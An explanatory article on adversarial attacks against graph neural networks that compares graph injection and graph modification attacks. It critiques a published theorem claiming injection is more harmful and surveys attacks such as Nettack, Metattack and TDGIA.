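# Graph injection attacks and graph modification attacks on graph neural networks: which does more harm, and how to compare them

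## Graph neural networks and the two kinds of attack

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network that takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes and the edges that join them, usually with a list of numbers, called features, describing each node. Molecules, friendship networks and collections of documents that cite one another can all be represented as graphs. Most research on attacking GNNs concerns node classification, where the model receives one large graph with labels on a few nodes and must predict the labels of the others.

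A GNN classifies a node partly by its neighbours, so anyone who can change the neighbourhood can influence the prediction. In a graph modification attack (GMA), the adversary edits the existing graph by adding or removing edges between existing nodes or by changing their features. In a graph injection attack (GIA), the adversary leaves the existing graph alone, adds new nodes, and chooses their features and edges. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, argued that injection is more flexible and, against an undefended model, provably more harmful. The significance of that claim depends on what each attacker is allowed to do and on how the GNN combines information from neighbours.

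### How a graph convolutional network classifies a paper

Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), the main target of most early attack papers. They tested it on several graphs, including Cora, a citation graph whose nodes are 2,708 papers and whose edges are 5,429 citation links. Each paper has 1,433 features recording the words it uses and belongs to one of seven classes, which can be thought of as topics. Kipf and Welling gave the model the features of every paper but only 20 labels per class, 140 in all. Because they ignored the direction of citations, a new paper that cites an old one becomes the old paper's neighbour without any edit to the old paper.

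A GNN works in layers. In each layer it replaces the representation of a node $u$ with a combination of that node's own representation and those of its neighbours $\mathcal{N}(u)$:

$$H_u^{(k)} = \sigma\big(W_k \cdot \rho(\{H_v^{(k-1)} : v \in \mathcal{N}(u) \cup \{u\}\})\big)$$

Here $H_u^{(0)}$ is the node's feature list, $\rho$ is a rule for combining neighbours, such as a sum or a mean, $W_k$ is a matrix of learned weights and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. GNNs differ mostly in $\rho$. The GCN uses a weighted sum, which in matrix form is

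$$H^{(k)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A} H^{(k-1)} W_k\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever a citation joins two papers. Adding the identity matrix $I$ gives each paper a self-loop, a link to itself, so that its own features count too. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains each node's degree, which is its number of links including the self-loop. Symmetric normalisation gives neighbour $v$'s contribution to $u$ a weight of $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the degrees of the two nodes.

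A small case shows what the weights do. Suppose a paper has three neighbours, so that $d_u = 4$ with the self-loop. Its own features get a weight of 1/4. A well-connected neighbour with eight links has $d_v = 9$ and gets $1/\sqrt{36}$, about 0.17. A neighbour whose only link is to this paper has $d_v = 2$ and gets $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35. The obscure neighbour counts for twice as much as the famous one, and for more than the paper itself. (Some implementations divide by $d_u$ alone, the row-wise normalisation, and then all of them get 1/4.)

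Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, so the prediction for each paper depends on papers up to two links away. The network ends with a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities over the seven topics.

This helps because papers tend to cite papers on the same topic. The tendency of connected nodes to have similar features or labels is called homophily, and the gain from it can be large. In *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018), a two-layer GCN reached an accuracy of 0.798, while a two-layer network with no access to the edges reached 0.559. The same mechanism also makes the network vulnerable. Zügner and Günnemann (2019) observed in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* that an attacker can change the prediction for a node without changing that node's own features or edges.

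### What each attacker may change

Let $G = (A, X)$ be the clean graph with $n$ nodes, where $A$ is the adjacency matrix and $X$ is a feature matrix with one row per node, and let $G' = (A', X')$ be the attacked graph. Both kinds of attacker look for the $G'$ that makes the model do worst on a set of target nodes, subject to a budget, but they differ in which graphs they can produce.

Chen and colleagues define modification by these limits:

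$$\|A' - A\|_0 \le \Delta_A, \qquad \|X' - X\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \qquad \Delta_A + \Delta_X \le \Delta$$

The first expression counts the entries of the adjacency matrix that differ. (In an undirected graph each edited edge appears twice, so some papers write $2\Delta$.) The second limits the change in each feature entry to at most $\epsilon$, and the third limits the combined total of edge and feature changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) had used a version for features that are 0 or 1, in which adding a word to a paper counts as much toward the total as adding a citation. It also defined a set of attacker nodes, which the adversary controls, and required every change to involve at least one of them. An attack that edits the target itself is a direct attack, and one that works only through other nodes is an influencer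 attack.

For injection the matrices grow. With a set $V_{\text{atk}}$ of new nodes,

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & P \\ P^{\top} & Q \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ R \end{pmatrix}$$

where $P$ holds the edges between old and new nodes, $Q$ the edges among the new ones, and $R$ the new nodes' features. The limits are

$$|V_{\text{atk}}| \le \Delta, \qquad 1 \le d_w \le b, \qquad \min(X) \le X_{w,i} \le \max(X)$$

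for every new node $w$ and every feature entry $i$. So there is a cap on the number of new nodes, a cap $b$ on the edges of each, and a feature range limit: no entry may fall outside the smallest and largest values anywhere in the original data. This last limit is loose. If the entries of $X$ are zeros and ones, an injected paper could contain every word in the vocabulary and still comply.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, set stricter rules. Two words may appear together in a fake paper only if they appear together in some real one, and each fake paper must have as many non-zero features as the average real paper. They also capped the total number of new edges instead of the edges per node. Such rules are meant to ensure unnoticeability, which requires the attacked graph to still look natural by some stated measure.

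The injector and the modifier can never produce the same graph, unless both do nothing. The injector adds nodes but must leave $A$ and $X$ unchanged in the block matrix, so it cannot delete a citation, add one between two existing papers or alter a word in either of them. The modifier cannot add nodes, so its graph always has $n$ nodes.

Injection and modification can have the same effect on predictions even when they produce different graphs. If an injector attaches one new node by a single edge to the earlier example paper with $d_u = 4$, the paper's degree rises to 5. The new node enters with weight $1/\sqrt{10}$, about 0.32, while the weight of the well-connected neighbour falls from 0.17 to 0.15 and that of the paper's own features from 0.25 to 0.20. The old citation remains but counts for less. Chen and colleagues argue that a suitably chosen new node can match the effect of a deletion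 or a feature edit on the model's output, although injection cannot make either change itself. Their claim that injection does more harm depends on its ability to match those effects.

Algorithms designed for modification can also be adapted easily for injection. Wang and colleagues did this by adding new nodes to the graph, then letting the algorithms edit only those nodes' edges and features. The two attacks therefore differ in what the attacker is allowed to change, not in technique. Their budgets also use different units, since one unit allows a single edit in a modification attack but a whole new node, with up to $b$ edges and a row of features, in an injection attack.

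### Attack settings

A result about either attack means little without the conditions under which the attacker worked. In an evasion attack the model has already finished training on clean data, and the attacker corrupts the graph on which it makes predictions. In a poisoning attack the attacker corrupts the graph first and the model trains on the result. Poisoning is the harder problem to solve, since every candidate change to the graph also changes the parameters that training will arrive at:

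$$\min_{G'} \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(G')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(G')\big)$$

For evasion, the clean training graph replaces $G'$ in the expression for $\theta^*$, and the parameters stay fixed.

The choice between evasion and poisoning is tied to the choice between transductive and inductive learning. In transductive learning, the training graph includes the test nodes with their features and edges but without their labels, as in Kipf and Welling's use of Cora. In inductive learning, the test nodes are unseen during training, like papers published after the model was built. Zügner and colleagues held that evasion is unrealistic for node classification, because a transductive model has to be retrained whenever the graph changes. Chen and colleagues prefer evasion with inductive learning. They object to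 poisoning because a defender who never sees a clean graph has nothing to compare the poisoned one with. As evidence, they trained a GCN on Cora with randomly reassigned labels. Its training accuracy came close to 100% even when every label was random, so a good fit to the training data doesn't show that the data are sound.

Both positions describe real systems. A classifier that its operators retrain every night on the current graph is open to poisoning, and one that stays fixed while new papers arrive is open to evasion. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) points out that in the transductive setting, a defender against injection can memorise the nodes seen in training and treat any other node as suspect.

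Finally, attacks differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the target model's architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker does not. In the definition that Zheng and colleagues use, a black-box attacker still sees the entire graph, all the features and the training labels, and can query the model a limited number of times. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020), a survey, calls attacks that rely on the training labels "gray-box" and reserves "black-box" for attackers who lack them. The same attack can therefore have different names in different papers.

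An attacker who cannot see the target model usually trains a stand-in, called a surrogate, on the available data and computes the attack against it, hoping that the attack will also work on the target. The surrogate is commonly a two-layer GCN without the non-linear step between its layers, $\text{softmax}(\hat{A}^2 X W)$. The entries of $\hat{A}^2$ then give the weight of each paper in the prediction for each other paper, so the effect of a change is quick to calculate.

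### The early attacks, 2018 to 2020

The terms of the comparison come from a handful of older papers. Nettack, the oldest modification attack in them, is still among the attacks compared in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026).

Zügner and colleagues presented Nettack in 2018 as the first study of adversarial attacks on graphs with node features. Nettack targets one node at a time. At each step it scores the permitted changes on a linear surrogate model, makes the most damaging one, and repeats until the budget runs out. It rejects changes that would visibly shift the degree distribution or combine words that do not belong together. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), a survey, lists as concurrent the work of Dai and colleagues, who changed only the graph's structure.

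In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann introduced Metattack, a poisoning attack meant to lower a model's accuracy across the whole graph. It treats the adjacency matrix like a hyperparameter, one of the settings that engineers tune before training. The attacker differentiates the final loss back through the entire training run to score every possible edge, then flips the edge with the highest score. A graph the size of Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of papers to score at each step. After small changes of this kind, a GCN could do worse than a simple baseline that ignored the edges.

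In October 2018, Wang, Cheng and colleagues described what they believed to be the first attack on GCNs by added nodes, in *Fake Node Attacks on Graph Convolutional Networks*. Histories of injection tend to begin with NIPA and AFGSM, which later papers date to 2020. The 2018 paper's greedy method starts from fake nodes with no features and no links to the graph, and at each step adds the one edge and the one feature expected to do the most damage. They reported that it reduced a GCN's accuracy to 0.03. In a second version, the attack had to fool both the GCN and a discriminator, a small network trained alongside it to tell fake nodes from real ones. This made the fake nodes harder to detect and the attack somewhat less successful.

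*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced NIPA, a poisoning attack that adds fake nodes with fake labels to the training set. A reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and reward, builds the attack edge by edge. With 27 fake nodes added to Cora, choosing a fake node, a partner for it and a label all at once would mean more than 500,000 options per step. NIPA splits the decision into three successive choices, which leaves fewer than 2,800 options to score.

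AFGSM, by Wang, Luo and colleagues, also poisons the training graph. It replaces the search with an approximate closed-form solution on a linear surrogate model, and its main advantage is speed on large graphs. Evasion attacks that use injection became prominent with KDD Cup 2020, a public competition, and with TDGIA, an attack that used the competition's setting.

### Why injection came to count as the practical attack

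Researchers first argued for injection attacks because they need less access than modification attacks. *TDGIA* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) argues that it is hard to change what a paper cites once it is out, but relatively easy to "publish" a fake paper. Wang and colleagues had made the same argument about social networks in 2018, since changing an existing user's links means breaking into an account or a server, while creating a fake user takes only a registration form. Zheng and colleagues call modification possible in theory but difficult in practice. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) still introduces injection as the answer to the practical limits of modification.

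Injection seems easier than modification as a general rule, but the evidence consists more of examples than of measurements of difficulty, and the examples vary in strength. A fake account can follow a stranger without consent, but a friendship link usually requires it, and Sun and colleagues accept that their attacker would have to manipulate real members into linking to the fake profiles. Modification can also be realistic. Zügner and colleagues had in mind a fraudster who hijacks a few existing accounts and uses them to mislead the model about another. Someone who already controls old accounts may find it easier to edit their links than to build up new accounts.

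An attacker who can create nodes may still produce an implausible graph. Chen and colleagues give the example of medical papers that cite, or are cited by, many linguistics papers. Either kind of attack can produce this pattern, which is unlikely to appear in a real citation graph.

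## The mathematical argument that injection can do more harm

Chen and colleagues base their claim that injection can do more harm on a theorem. Its proof replaces each of the modifier's edits with a new node, then adjusts that node's features to do further damage. If the replacement always works, an injector with the same budget can always do at least as much harm as a modifier. Most of the proof uses only the weight that a GCN gives to the edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, which is $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$, where $d_u$ and $d_v$ are the nodes' degrees.

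### The theorem and its conditions

Chen and colleagues define an attacker's threat as the lowest attack loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$ that the attacker can reach within the budget. The attack loss is usually the negative of the training loss, so a lower value means more harm. Their Theorem 1 compares the two threats:

$$\forall\, \Delta_{\text{GMA}} \ge 0 \;\; \exists\, \Delta_{\text{GIA}} \le \Delta_{\text{GMA}} : \quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(G'_{\text{GIA}})\big) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}\big(f_\theta(G'_{\text{GMA}})\big) \le 0$$

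For any modifier budget, an injector with an equal or smaller budget can do at least as much harm. The result requires a linearised GNN, $H^{(k)} = \hat{A}^k X \Theta$, which is a GNN without its non-linear steps. The model has no defence, and its parameters stay fixed, so this is an evasion attack. The clean graph must have no isolated nodes and at least as many edges as nodes, and both budgets must be far smaller than the number of nodes. Both attackers must use optimal attacks.

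The inequality is not strict, so the two attacks could be equally harmful, whereas the paper's abstract describes injection as "provably more harmful". The mention of a smaller budget adds little. An attacker with a larger budget can always leave part of it unused, so the theorem is equivalent to the same statement with equal budgets.

The theorem also makes the strong assumption that attackers find the best possible attack. An attacker must know the model to do this, but the paper's experiments use a black-box setting in which the attacker works on a surrogate. Practical attacks are greedy or gradient-based and rarely find the optimum. The theorem compares only the best attacks under each set of rules, so a particular modification algorithm may still do more harm than a particular injection algorithm.

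### Replacing an added edge with a new node

Suppose the modifier attacks a target $u$ by adding an edge to a node $v$ of another class. Let $d_u$ and $d_v$ be their degrees before the attack, counting self-loops. The edge raises both degrees by one, and in a one-layer model the features of $v$ now reach $u$ with weight $1/\sqrt{(d_u+1)(d_v+1)}$.

The injector instead adds a new node $w$ with one edge to $u$ and one to $v$. With its self-loop, $w$ has degree 3, so its features reach $u$ with weight $1/\sqrt{3(d_u+1)}$. The degree of $u$ rises to $d_u+1$ in both attacks, which means that its old neighbours lose the same amount of weight in both. The effect on $u$ is therefore identical if

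$$\frac{X_w}{\sqrt{3(d_u+1)}} = \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad X_w = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\, X_v$$

The condition about isolated nodes matters because if $v$ has at least one neighbour, then $d_v \ge 2$ and the factor in front of $X_v$ is at most 1. When $d_v = 11$, the factor is exactly one half, so each of the new node's feature values is half of $v$'s. Chen and colleagues assume a feature range that includes zero, so shrinking permitted features always keeps them within the range.

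They call this replacement the plural mapping, $\mathcal{M}_2$. Once $w$ matches the added edge, the injector can still change $X_w$, and any change that lowers the attack loss makes injection strictly more harmful. Chen and colleagues make these changes with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the features in the most damaging direction and returns them to the permitted range whenever they leave it. To test the idea, they ran a gradient-based modification attack, replaced each added edge with a new node joined to the edge's two endpoints, and optimised the new nodes' features with PGD.

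The second edge, from $w$ to $v$, does not help the attack on $u$ in a one-layer model. A new node joined only to $u$ has degree 2 and weight $1/\sqrt{2(d_u+1)}$, so it can match the effect on $u$ of an edge added directly between $u$ and $v$ with even smaller features. The link to $v$ matters for $u$ once the model has a second layer.

### More layers, other edits and non-linear models

In a two-layer model, $v$ also passes on what it has gathered from its own neighbours, and $w$ passes on features from both $u$ and $v$. Setting the two results for $u$ equal gives

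$$\Big(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{d_u+1}\Big) X_w = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\Big(\frac{X_v}{d_u+1} + H'_v\Big) - \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\Big(\frac{X_u}{\sqrt{d_u+1}} + \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_v+1}}\Big)$$

where $H'_v$ is the representation of $v$ after the first layer in the modified graph. The bracket on the left covers the two routes by which $w$'s own features reach $u$ in two steps. On the right, the first term is what $v$ would have delivered over the added edge, and the second subtracts what $w$ relays from its neighbours anyway. (The published equation omits a factor of $1/(d_u+1)$ in two places, which the form above restores.) The bracket on the left is positive, so the equation always has a solution. Chen and colleagues then state, without a separate calculation, that the solution lies within the feature range.

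For deeper models they argue by induction. They call the entry of $\hat{A}^k$ for $u$ and $v$ the influence score $I^k_{uv}$, fold the influence of $v$'s neighbours into that of $v$, and obtain

$$\big(I^k_{\text{GMA},uv} - I^k_{\text{GIA},uv}\big) X_v = I^k_{\text{GIA},uw} X_w$$

Since the new node influences $u$ at least as strongly as $v$ did over the added edge, the required $X_w$ is again $X_v$ scaled down.

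For deleted edges and changed features, the proof uses a simpler mapping, $\mathcal{M}_1$, which connects one new node only to $u$. Changing the features of $u$ or of a node within $k$ steps of it alters $u$'s representation, and the new node produces the same change directly. For deleted edges, the paper argues intuitively, without a calculation, that removing a helpful edge and adding a harmful one both raise the predicted probability of the other classes.

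The step to non-linear GNNs relies on a result by Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*. They defined the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ as the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of $x$'s final representation with respect to $y$'s features. They showed that, in a $k$-layer GCN that averages over neighbours, each node's relative influence on $x$ equals, in expectation, the probability that a $k$-step random walk from $x$ ends at that node. The proof assumes that every path through the network is active with the same probability. They obtained a nearly equivalent result for the symmetric normalisation used by Kipf and Welling, and influence maps of trained GCNs looked close to the theory.

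Chen and colleagues replace the entries of $\hat{A}^k$ with these random-walk scores and conclude that the matched attacks have equal expected loss. This argument is much weaker than the one for the linear case. Xu and colleagues' measure discards the sign of each derivative, but an attacker needs to know which way a change will push the prediction. The result also concerns influence, not loss. Because the loss is a nonlinear function of the scores, two attacks with the same average effect on the scores can have different average losses. In a single trained network, which has its own pattern of active paths, the matched node may do more or less harm than the edge. Chen and colleagues note that methods based on linearised GNNs hardly carry over to GNNs with normalisation layers, and they expect transformers to be harder still.

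### A worked example

A one-layer model with a single feature shows how much each advantage is worth. Let a positive score mean one class and a negative score the other. The target $u$ has feature $+0.3$ and two neighbours with $+0.3$, and all three have degree 3 with self-loops. Each contributes $0.3/3$, so the clean score is $+0.3$. Now connect $u$ to $m$ attack nodes with feature $x$, each of which ends up with degree $D$. The score becomes

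$$s = \frac{0.3}{3+m} + \frac{2 \times 0.3}{\sqrt{3(3+m)}} + \frac{m\,x}{\sqrt{D(3+m)}}$$

| Attack on $u$ | Smallest number that flips $u$ | Score with one fewer | Score after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edges to existing nodes at −0.3 whose degree becomes 12 | 6 | +0.007 | −0.024 |
| Edges to existing nodes at −0.3 whose degree becomes 3 | 3 | +0.060 | −0.021 |
| Injected nodes at −0.3, joined only to $u$ | 3 | +0.025 | −0.068 |
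| Injected nodes at −1, joined only to $u$ | 1 | +0.300 | −0.105 |

A modifier who connects $u$ to well-connected nodes needs twice as many edits as the injector, but one who connects it to nodes with a single existing neighbour needs three, the same number as the injector. The injected nodes still have a slightly larger weight, because they have degree 2 and an existing node has at least degree 3 once it is connected to $u$, but in this example the difference doesn't reduce the number of nodes the injector needs. Choosing the features freely does reduce it, to a single node at $-1$ when the feature range is $[-1, 1]$.

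Suitable partners are usually easy to find. Xu and colleagues note that most nodes in citation networks have few connections, and modification attacks already seem to pick such nodes. *GUARD* (2022) ran three edge-adding attacks on two citation graphs, Cora and PubMed. Most of the 500 nodes that each attack chose most often as partners on each graph had a degree of 2 or less. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the chosen partners usually had a lower degree than the average node and belonged to a different class from the target.

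Low degree helps an attacker only against models that weight neighbours roughly as the GCN does. According to *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), the strongest attacks on SVD-GCN, a defended version of the GCN, connect nodes of very high degree, because that model is sensitive to changes around such nodes.

### Features and shared targets

The example also oversimplifies the injector's advantage in features. A feature range of $[-1, 1]$ means that some existing node has a value of $-1$ or $1$. If a node at $-1$ has a single neighbour, the modifier can connect $u$ to it and lower the score to about $-0.04$ with one edge. So with only one feature, the modifier can sometimes match the injector.

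With many features this becomes much harder. In a linear one-layer model with two classes, let $\theta_i$ be the weight of feature $i$ in favour of the target's correct class. A new node joined to $u$ changes its score by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_w(d_u+1)}} \sum_i \theta_i X_{w,i}$$

apart from the weight that $u$'s old neighbours lose. The injector can set each $X_{w,i}$ separately, so the most harmful choice puts every entry at one end of the range: the lowest value where $\theta_i$ is positive and the highest where it is negative. On a citation graph with one feature per word, this gives a fake paper that contains every word counting against the target's topic and none counting in favour of it. A modifier who only adds edges must make do with the words of real papers. No single real paper is likely to come near that extreme, even if each value occurs somewhere in the data.

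This freedom depends on how strictly the attacker is limited. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) varied three limits on an injection attack called GA2C. The number of injected nodes mattered most, and injecting three per target lowered a GCN's accuracy to between 50% and 60% on every dataset. The number of edges per node came second, and the number of features per node mattered least. Raising the feature limit beyond 1.5 times its starting value had little further effect. The experiment varied how many features a new node could have, not how extreme their values could be, so it doesn't contradict the formula above. It does suggest that freely chosen features may help the attacker less under stricter limits.

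An injector can also use one node against several targets. Suppose the graph contains several targets like $u$, each with its own two neighbours, and the injector joins one new node at $-1$ to $m$ of them. The new node then has degree $m+1$, and each target's score becomes

$$0.248 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{m+1}}$$

With three targets, each score is about $-0.002$, so one injected node flips all three. With four, each score is about $+0.025$, so none flips. Sharing the node works only while every target receives enough weight, and it works best on targets that need only a small change in score to flip.

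Chen and colleagues use the same possibility to argue that injection may need a smaller budget than modification. Their mapping tends to produce many similar nodes, which the attacker can merge and then optimise again. They don't calculate how much weight the merged node loses as its degree rises.

The harm from injection also depends on which existing nodes it targets. Zou and colleagues attach new nodes to existing nodes that their formula rates as structurally vulnerable, before choosing the new nodes' features. A variant by Chen and colleagues multiplies a measure of the model's uncertainty about node $u$ by $0.9/\sqrt{b d_u} + 0.1/d_u$. The first term is proportional to the weight of a new node of degree $b$ at $u$, so nodes with few neighbours rank as the easiest targets.

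### Gaps in the proof

The one-layer argument is sound for added edges and a single target, but the rest of the argument is weaker. The objections below, including the counterexamples, come from working through the equations, not from a published critique.

The first is that the theorem counts one node as one edit, although each node in $\mathcal{M}_2$ brings two edges. If each edge counted as one unit, the injector would need twice the modifier's budget. In a one-layer model, the injector can drop the edge to $v$ and still match the attack on $u$, using one injected edge for each modified edge. For deeper models, the proof does not show how to do this. Other papers do count edges. For example, *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports its injection attacks by the share of edges perturbed. The theorem's result depends on how one budget is converted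 into the other.

A more serious problem arises when the attacker has several targets. Chen and colleagues define $\mathcal{M}_2$ as a mapping that leaves the prediction unchanged for every node in the original graph, but their proof matches the prediction only for $u$. A one-layer match at $v$ would require $X_w = \sqrt{3}\,X_u/\sqrt{d_u+1}$, while the match at $u$ requires $X_w$ to be a multiple of $X_v$. If $u$ and $v$ belong to different classes, these requirements conflict.

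This can make the theorem fail. Take a one-layer model with two classes and a feature range of $[-1, 1]$. Target $u$ has feature $+1$ and one neighbour at $-0.2$, and target $v$ has feature $-1$ and one neighbour at $+0.2$. Neither neighbour has any other links. The clean scores are $+0.4$ and $-0.4$, and both are correct. If the modifier connects $u$ to $v$, the score of $u$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{3} - \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{6}} - \frac{1}{3} \approx -0.08$$

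and that of $v$ becomes $+0.08$, so one edge causes two errors. An injected node must have a negative feature to flip $u$ and a positive one to flip $v$, so one injected node can cause only one error. Cross-entropy loss, summed over the two targets, also ranks the modification as more harmful. The rest of the graph can be as large as the theorem requires, because a one-layer model sees only direct neighbours.

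With three or more classes, injected features typical of a third class might pull both targets away from their correct labels. But the theorem as stated does not limit the number of targets, and Chen and colleagues target every test node in their comparison.

When features cannot be negative, as with raw word counts or binary features, an injected node cannot always reproduce the effect of deleting an edge. Suppose a word appears in $v$ but not in $u$ or any of $u$'s other neighbours. If the modifier deletes the edge between $u$ and $v$, the word disappears from $u$'s one-layer representation. To cancel the word without deleting the edge, a new node joined to $u$ would need a negative entry for that word, $-\sqrt{2/d_v}$.

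An extreme case shows that this can affect the result as well as the method. Suppose the graph has one feature, with values between 0 and 1, and a higher value always favours $u$'s correct class. If $v$ has the value 1 while $u$ and its other neighbours have 0, deleting the edge between $u$ and $v$ reduces the score to zero. Injected nodes can dilute $v$'s contribution, but their own contributions can't be negative, so no number of them will bring the score to zero. This graph is artificial. On a real citation graph, the injector could add words from other topics, which might well flip the prediction. Chen and colleagues also rescale their features before attacking, which can produce negative values.

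The deletion gap probably matters little in practice. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* found that the strongest attacks on every model tested mostly added edges. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier, similar finding as their reason for focusing on added edges.

The mapping for added edges can also fail when features must be non-negative. Suppose there are two layers and a word appears in $u$ but not in $v$ or $v$'s neighbours. If $d_v$ is above 2, the new node passes this word back to $u$ with more weight than $v$ would have, and only a negative entry in $X_w$ could correct for it. If features must be 0 or 1, the mapping can fail even with one layer, because the new node cannot have fractional features. The attacker loses little in that case, since copying all of $v$'s words into the new node affects $u$ more strongly than the added edge did.

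The feature range can be too narrow even when it includes negative values. The induction treats $v$'s neighbours as part of $v$, which obscures how much they can contribute in a two-layer model. Suppose $u$ has feature $+0.3$ and degree 3, as in the worked example, and $v$ is a hub with nine neighbours that have no other links. Suppose also that $v$ and all nine neighbours have the lowest permitted value, $-1$. Adding an edge between $u$ and $v$ lets $u$ receive the features that $v$ has aggregated from its neighbours. To match this, the two-layer equation requires $X_w \approx -1.83$, well outside the range. Some other injected node might do equal harm, but the proof doesn't show that one exists.

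For feature edits, the equation leaves out the weight that $u$'s existing neighbours lose when $u$'s degree rises. A new node's features can also have less weight than $u$'s own. If $u$ has degree 2, its own features have weight 1/2 in a one-layer model, while those of a new node joined only to $u$ have weight $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41. The injector can usually make up the difference if the modifier may change each entry only slightly, since a new node can use the whole feature range, but the theorem doesn't include this condition.

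### How later papers use the theorem

Published rebuttals and independent proofs of Theorem 1 are hard to find, and later work tends to cite it as settled. *Intruding with Words* (2024), which studies injection attacks that must produce actual text, describes modification attacks as "theoretically inferior" to injection attacks in performance and cites Chen and colleagues. That wording omits the theorem's conditions, including the absence of a defence. Chen and colleagues' second theorem reverses the ranking for a model that removes edges between dissimilar nodes.

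*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) raises a different problem, about what counts as harm. It uses synthetic graphs, where the process that generated the data determines each node's most likely class. For nodes with few neighbours, adding one or two edges often changed that class. If a model changes its prediction after such an attack, the new prediction may be correct, but the attack loss in Theorem 1 treats the original label as correct however many edges or nodes the attacker adds.

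## Head-to-head experiments, a competition and a benchmark

Theorem 1 is about optimal attacks, but experiments have to compare particular algorithms. Chen and colleagues ran an injection attack and a modification attack against the same undefended model. The KDD Cup competition tested only injection, and the Graph Robustness Benchmark tested both kinds of attack, each under its own rules.

### Turning a modification attack into an injection attack

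Chen and colleagues derived their modification attack from Metattack, but without the differentiation through training. The model's parameters stay fixed in an evasion attack, so the attacker needs only the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the adjacency matrix. Each entry of this gradient estimates how the loss would respond to a stronger link between two nodes. Because the attacker wants a lower loss, it flips edges by this rule:

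$$A_{uv}: 0 \to 1 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} \le 0, \qquad A_{uv}: 1 \to 0 \;\text{ if }\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A_{uv}} \ge 0$$

At each step the attacker picks the largest entry that fits the rule. Chen and colleagues write "maximum entry", which presumably means the largest in absolute size, since otherwise the attacker would try the least harmful additions first. The attacker may not change edges in the training graph, and every test node is a target.

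The injection attack starts from the finished modification attack, applies the plural mapping to each added edge, and then optimises the new nodes' features. Deleted edges have no counterpart in the injection attack, so it never injects more nodes than the modification attack made edits, although it adds twice as many edges as the modification attack did.

Injection consistently did more harm than modification when the network had no defence. Chen and colleagues show this in charts but do not state the size of the gap in the text.

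The design made some advantage for injection almost certain. The injection attack starts with the edges chosen by the modification attack and then gets a further round of optimisation, which the modification attack does not. The modification attack also could not change any features, although its formal definition allows this. Chen and colleagues say they imposed this restriction because earlier work had found edge changes more harmful, and because their own proof implies that a feature edit can do no more damage than a matching injection. Relying on the proof meant assuming part of what an experiment could have tested.

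So the experiment supports a fairly narrow claim, that choosing features freely adds harm once the new nodes are in place. The gap between the two attacks might close if the modifier had a better search method, or widen if the injector chose its own targets instead of using the modifier's.

The choice of algorithm can matter a good deal. In other experiments in the same paper, Chen and colleagues compared several injection attacks on Cora and on Arxiv, a larger citation graph, and averaged accuracy over all the models they tested, both ordinary and defended. On Cora, TDGIA, which chooses its targets carefully, lowered the average from 84.74% on the clean graph to 66.86%, but randomly placed nodes with PGD-optimised features lowered it further, to 61.09%. On Arxiv the order reversed, with 49.73% for TDGIA and 54.23% for random placement. Because two injection attacks can differ by about five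 points in either direction, a gap of that size between one injection algorithm and one modification algorithm is weak evidence about the two kinds of attack in general.

The paper's main result tables include only injection attacks, so they do not help with the comparison. Chen and colleagues left out Nettack because its fast updates are hard to apply to their surrogate model, and they adapted Metattack's method to place injected nodes.

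### The KDD Cup and TDGIA

KDD Cup 2020 tested injection on a much larger scale. The organisers supplied a citation graph with more than 600,000 papers and millions of links, and let attackers add up to 500 nodes. Attackers could not see the target models or the labels of the target papers, and they could inject nodes only after the models were trained. Other participants submitted the defended models.

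Hundreds of teams took part in the competition, but the best attack lowered the target models' performance by just 3.7%, according to Zou and colleagues. Their own attack, TDGIA, lowered it by 8.08% while adding nodes equal to only 1% of the number of target nodes.

TDGIA chooses the new nodes' edges before their features, which keeps the problem manageable on a large graph. It ranks existing nodes by how strongly a new neighbour would affect them, which generally favours nodes with few links, and connects the new nodes in sequence to the highest-ranked ones. It then optimises the new nodes' features against a surrogate model, using a smoothed attack loss.

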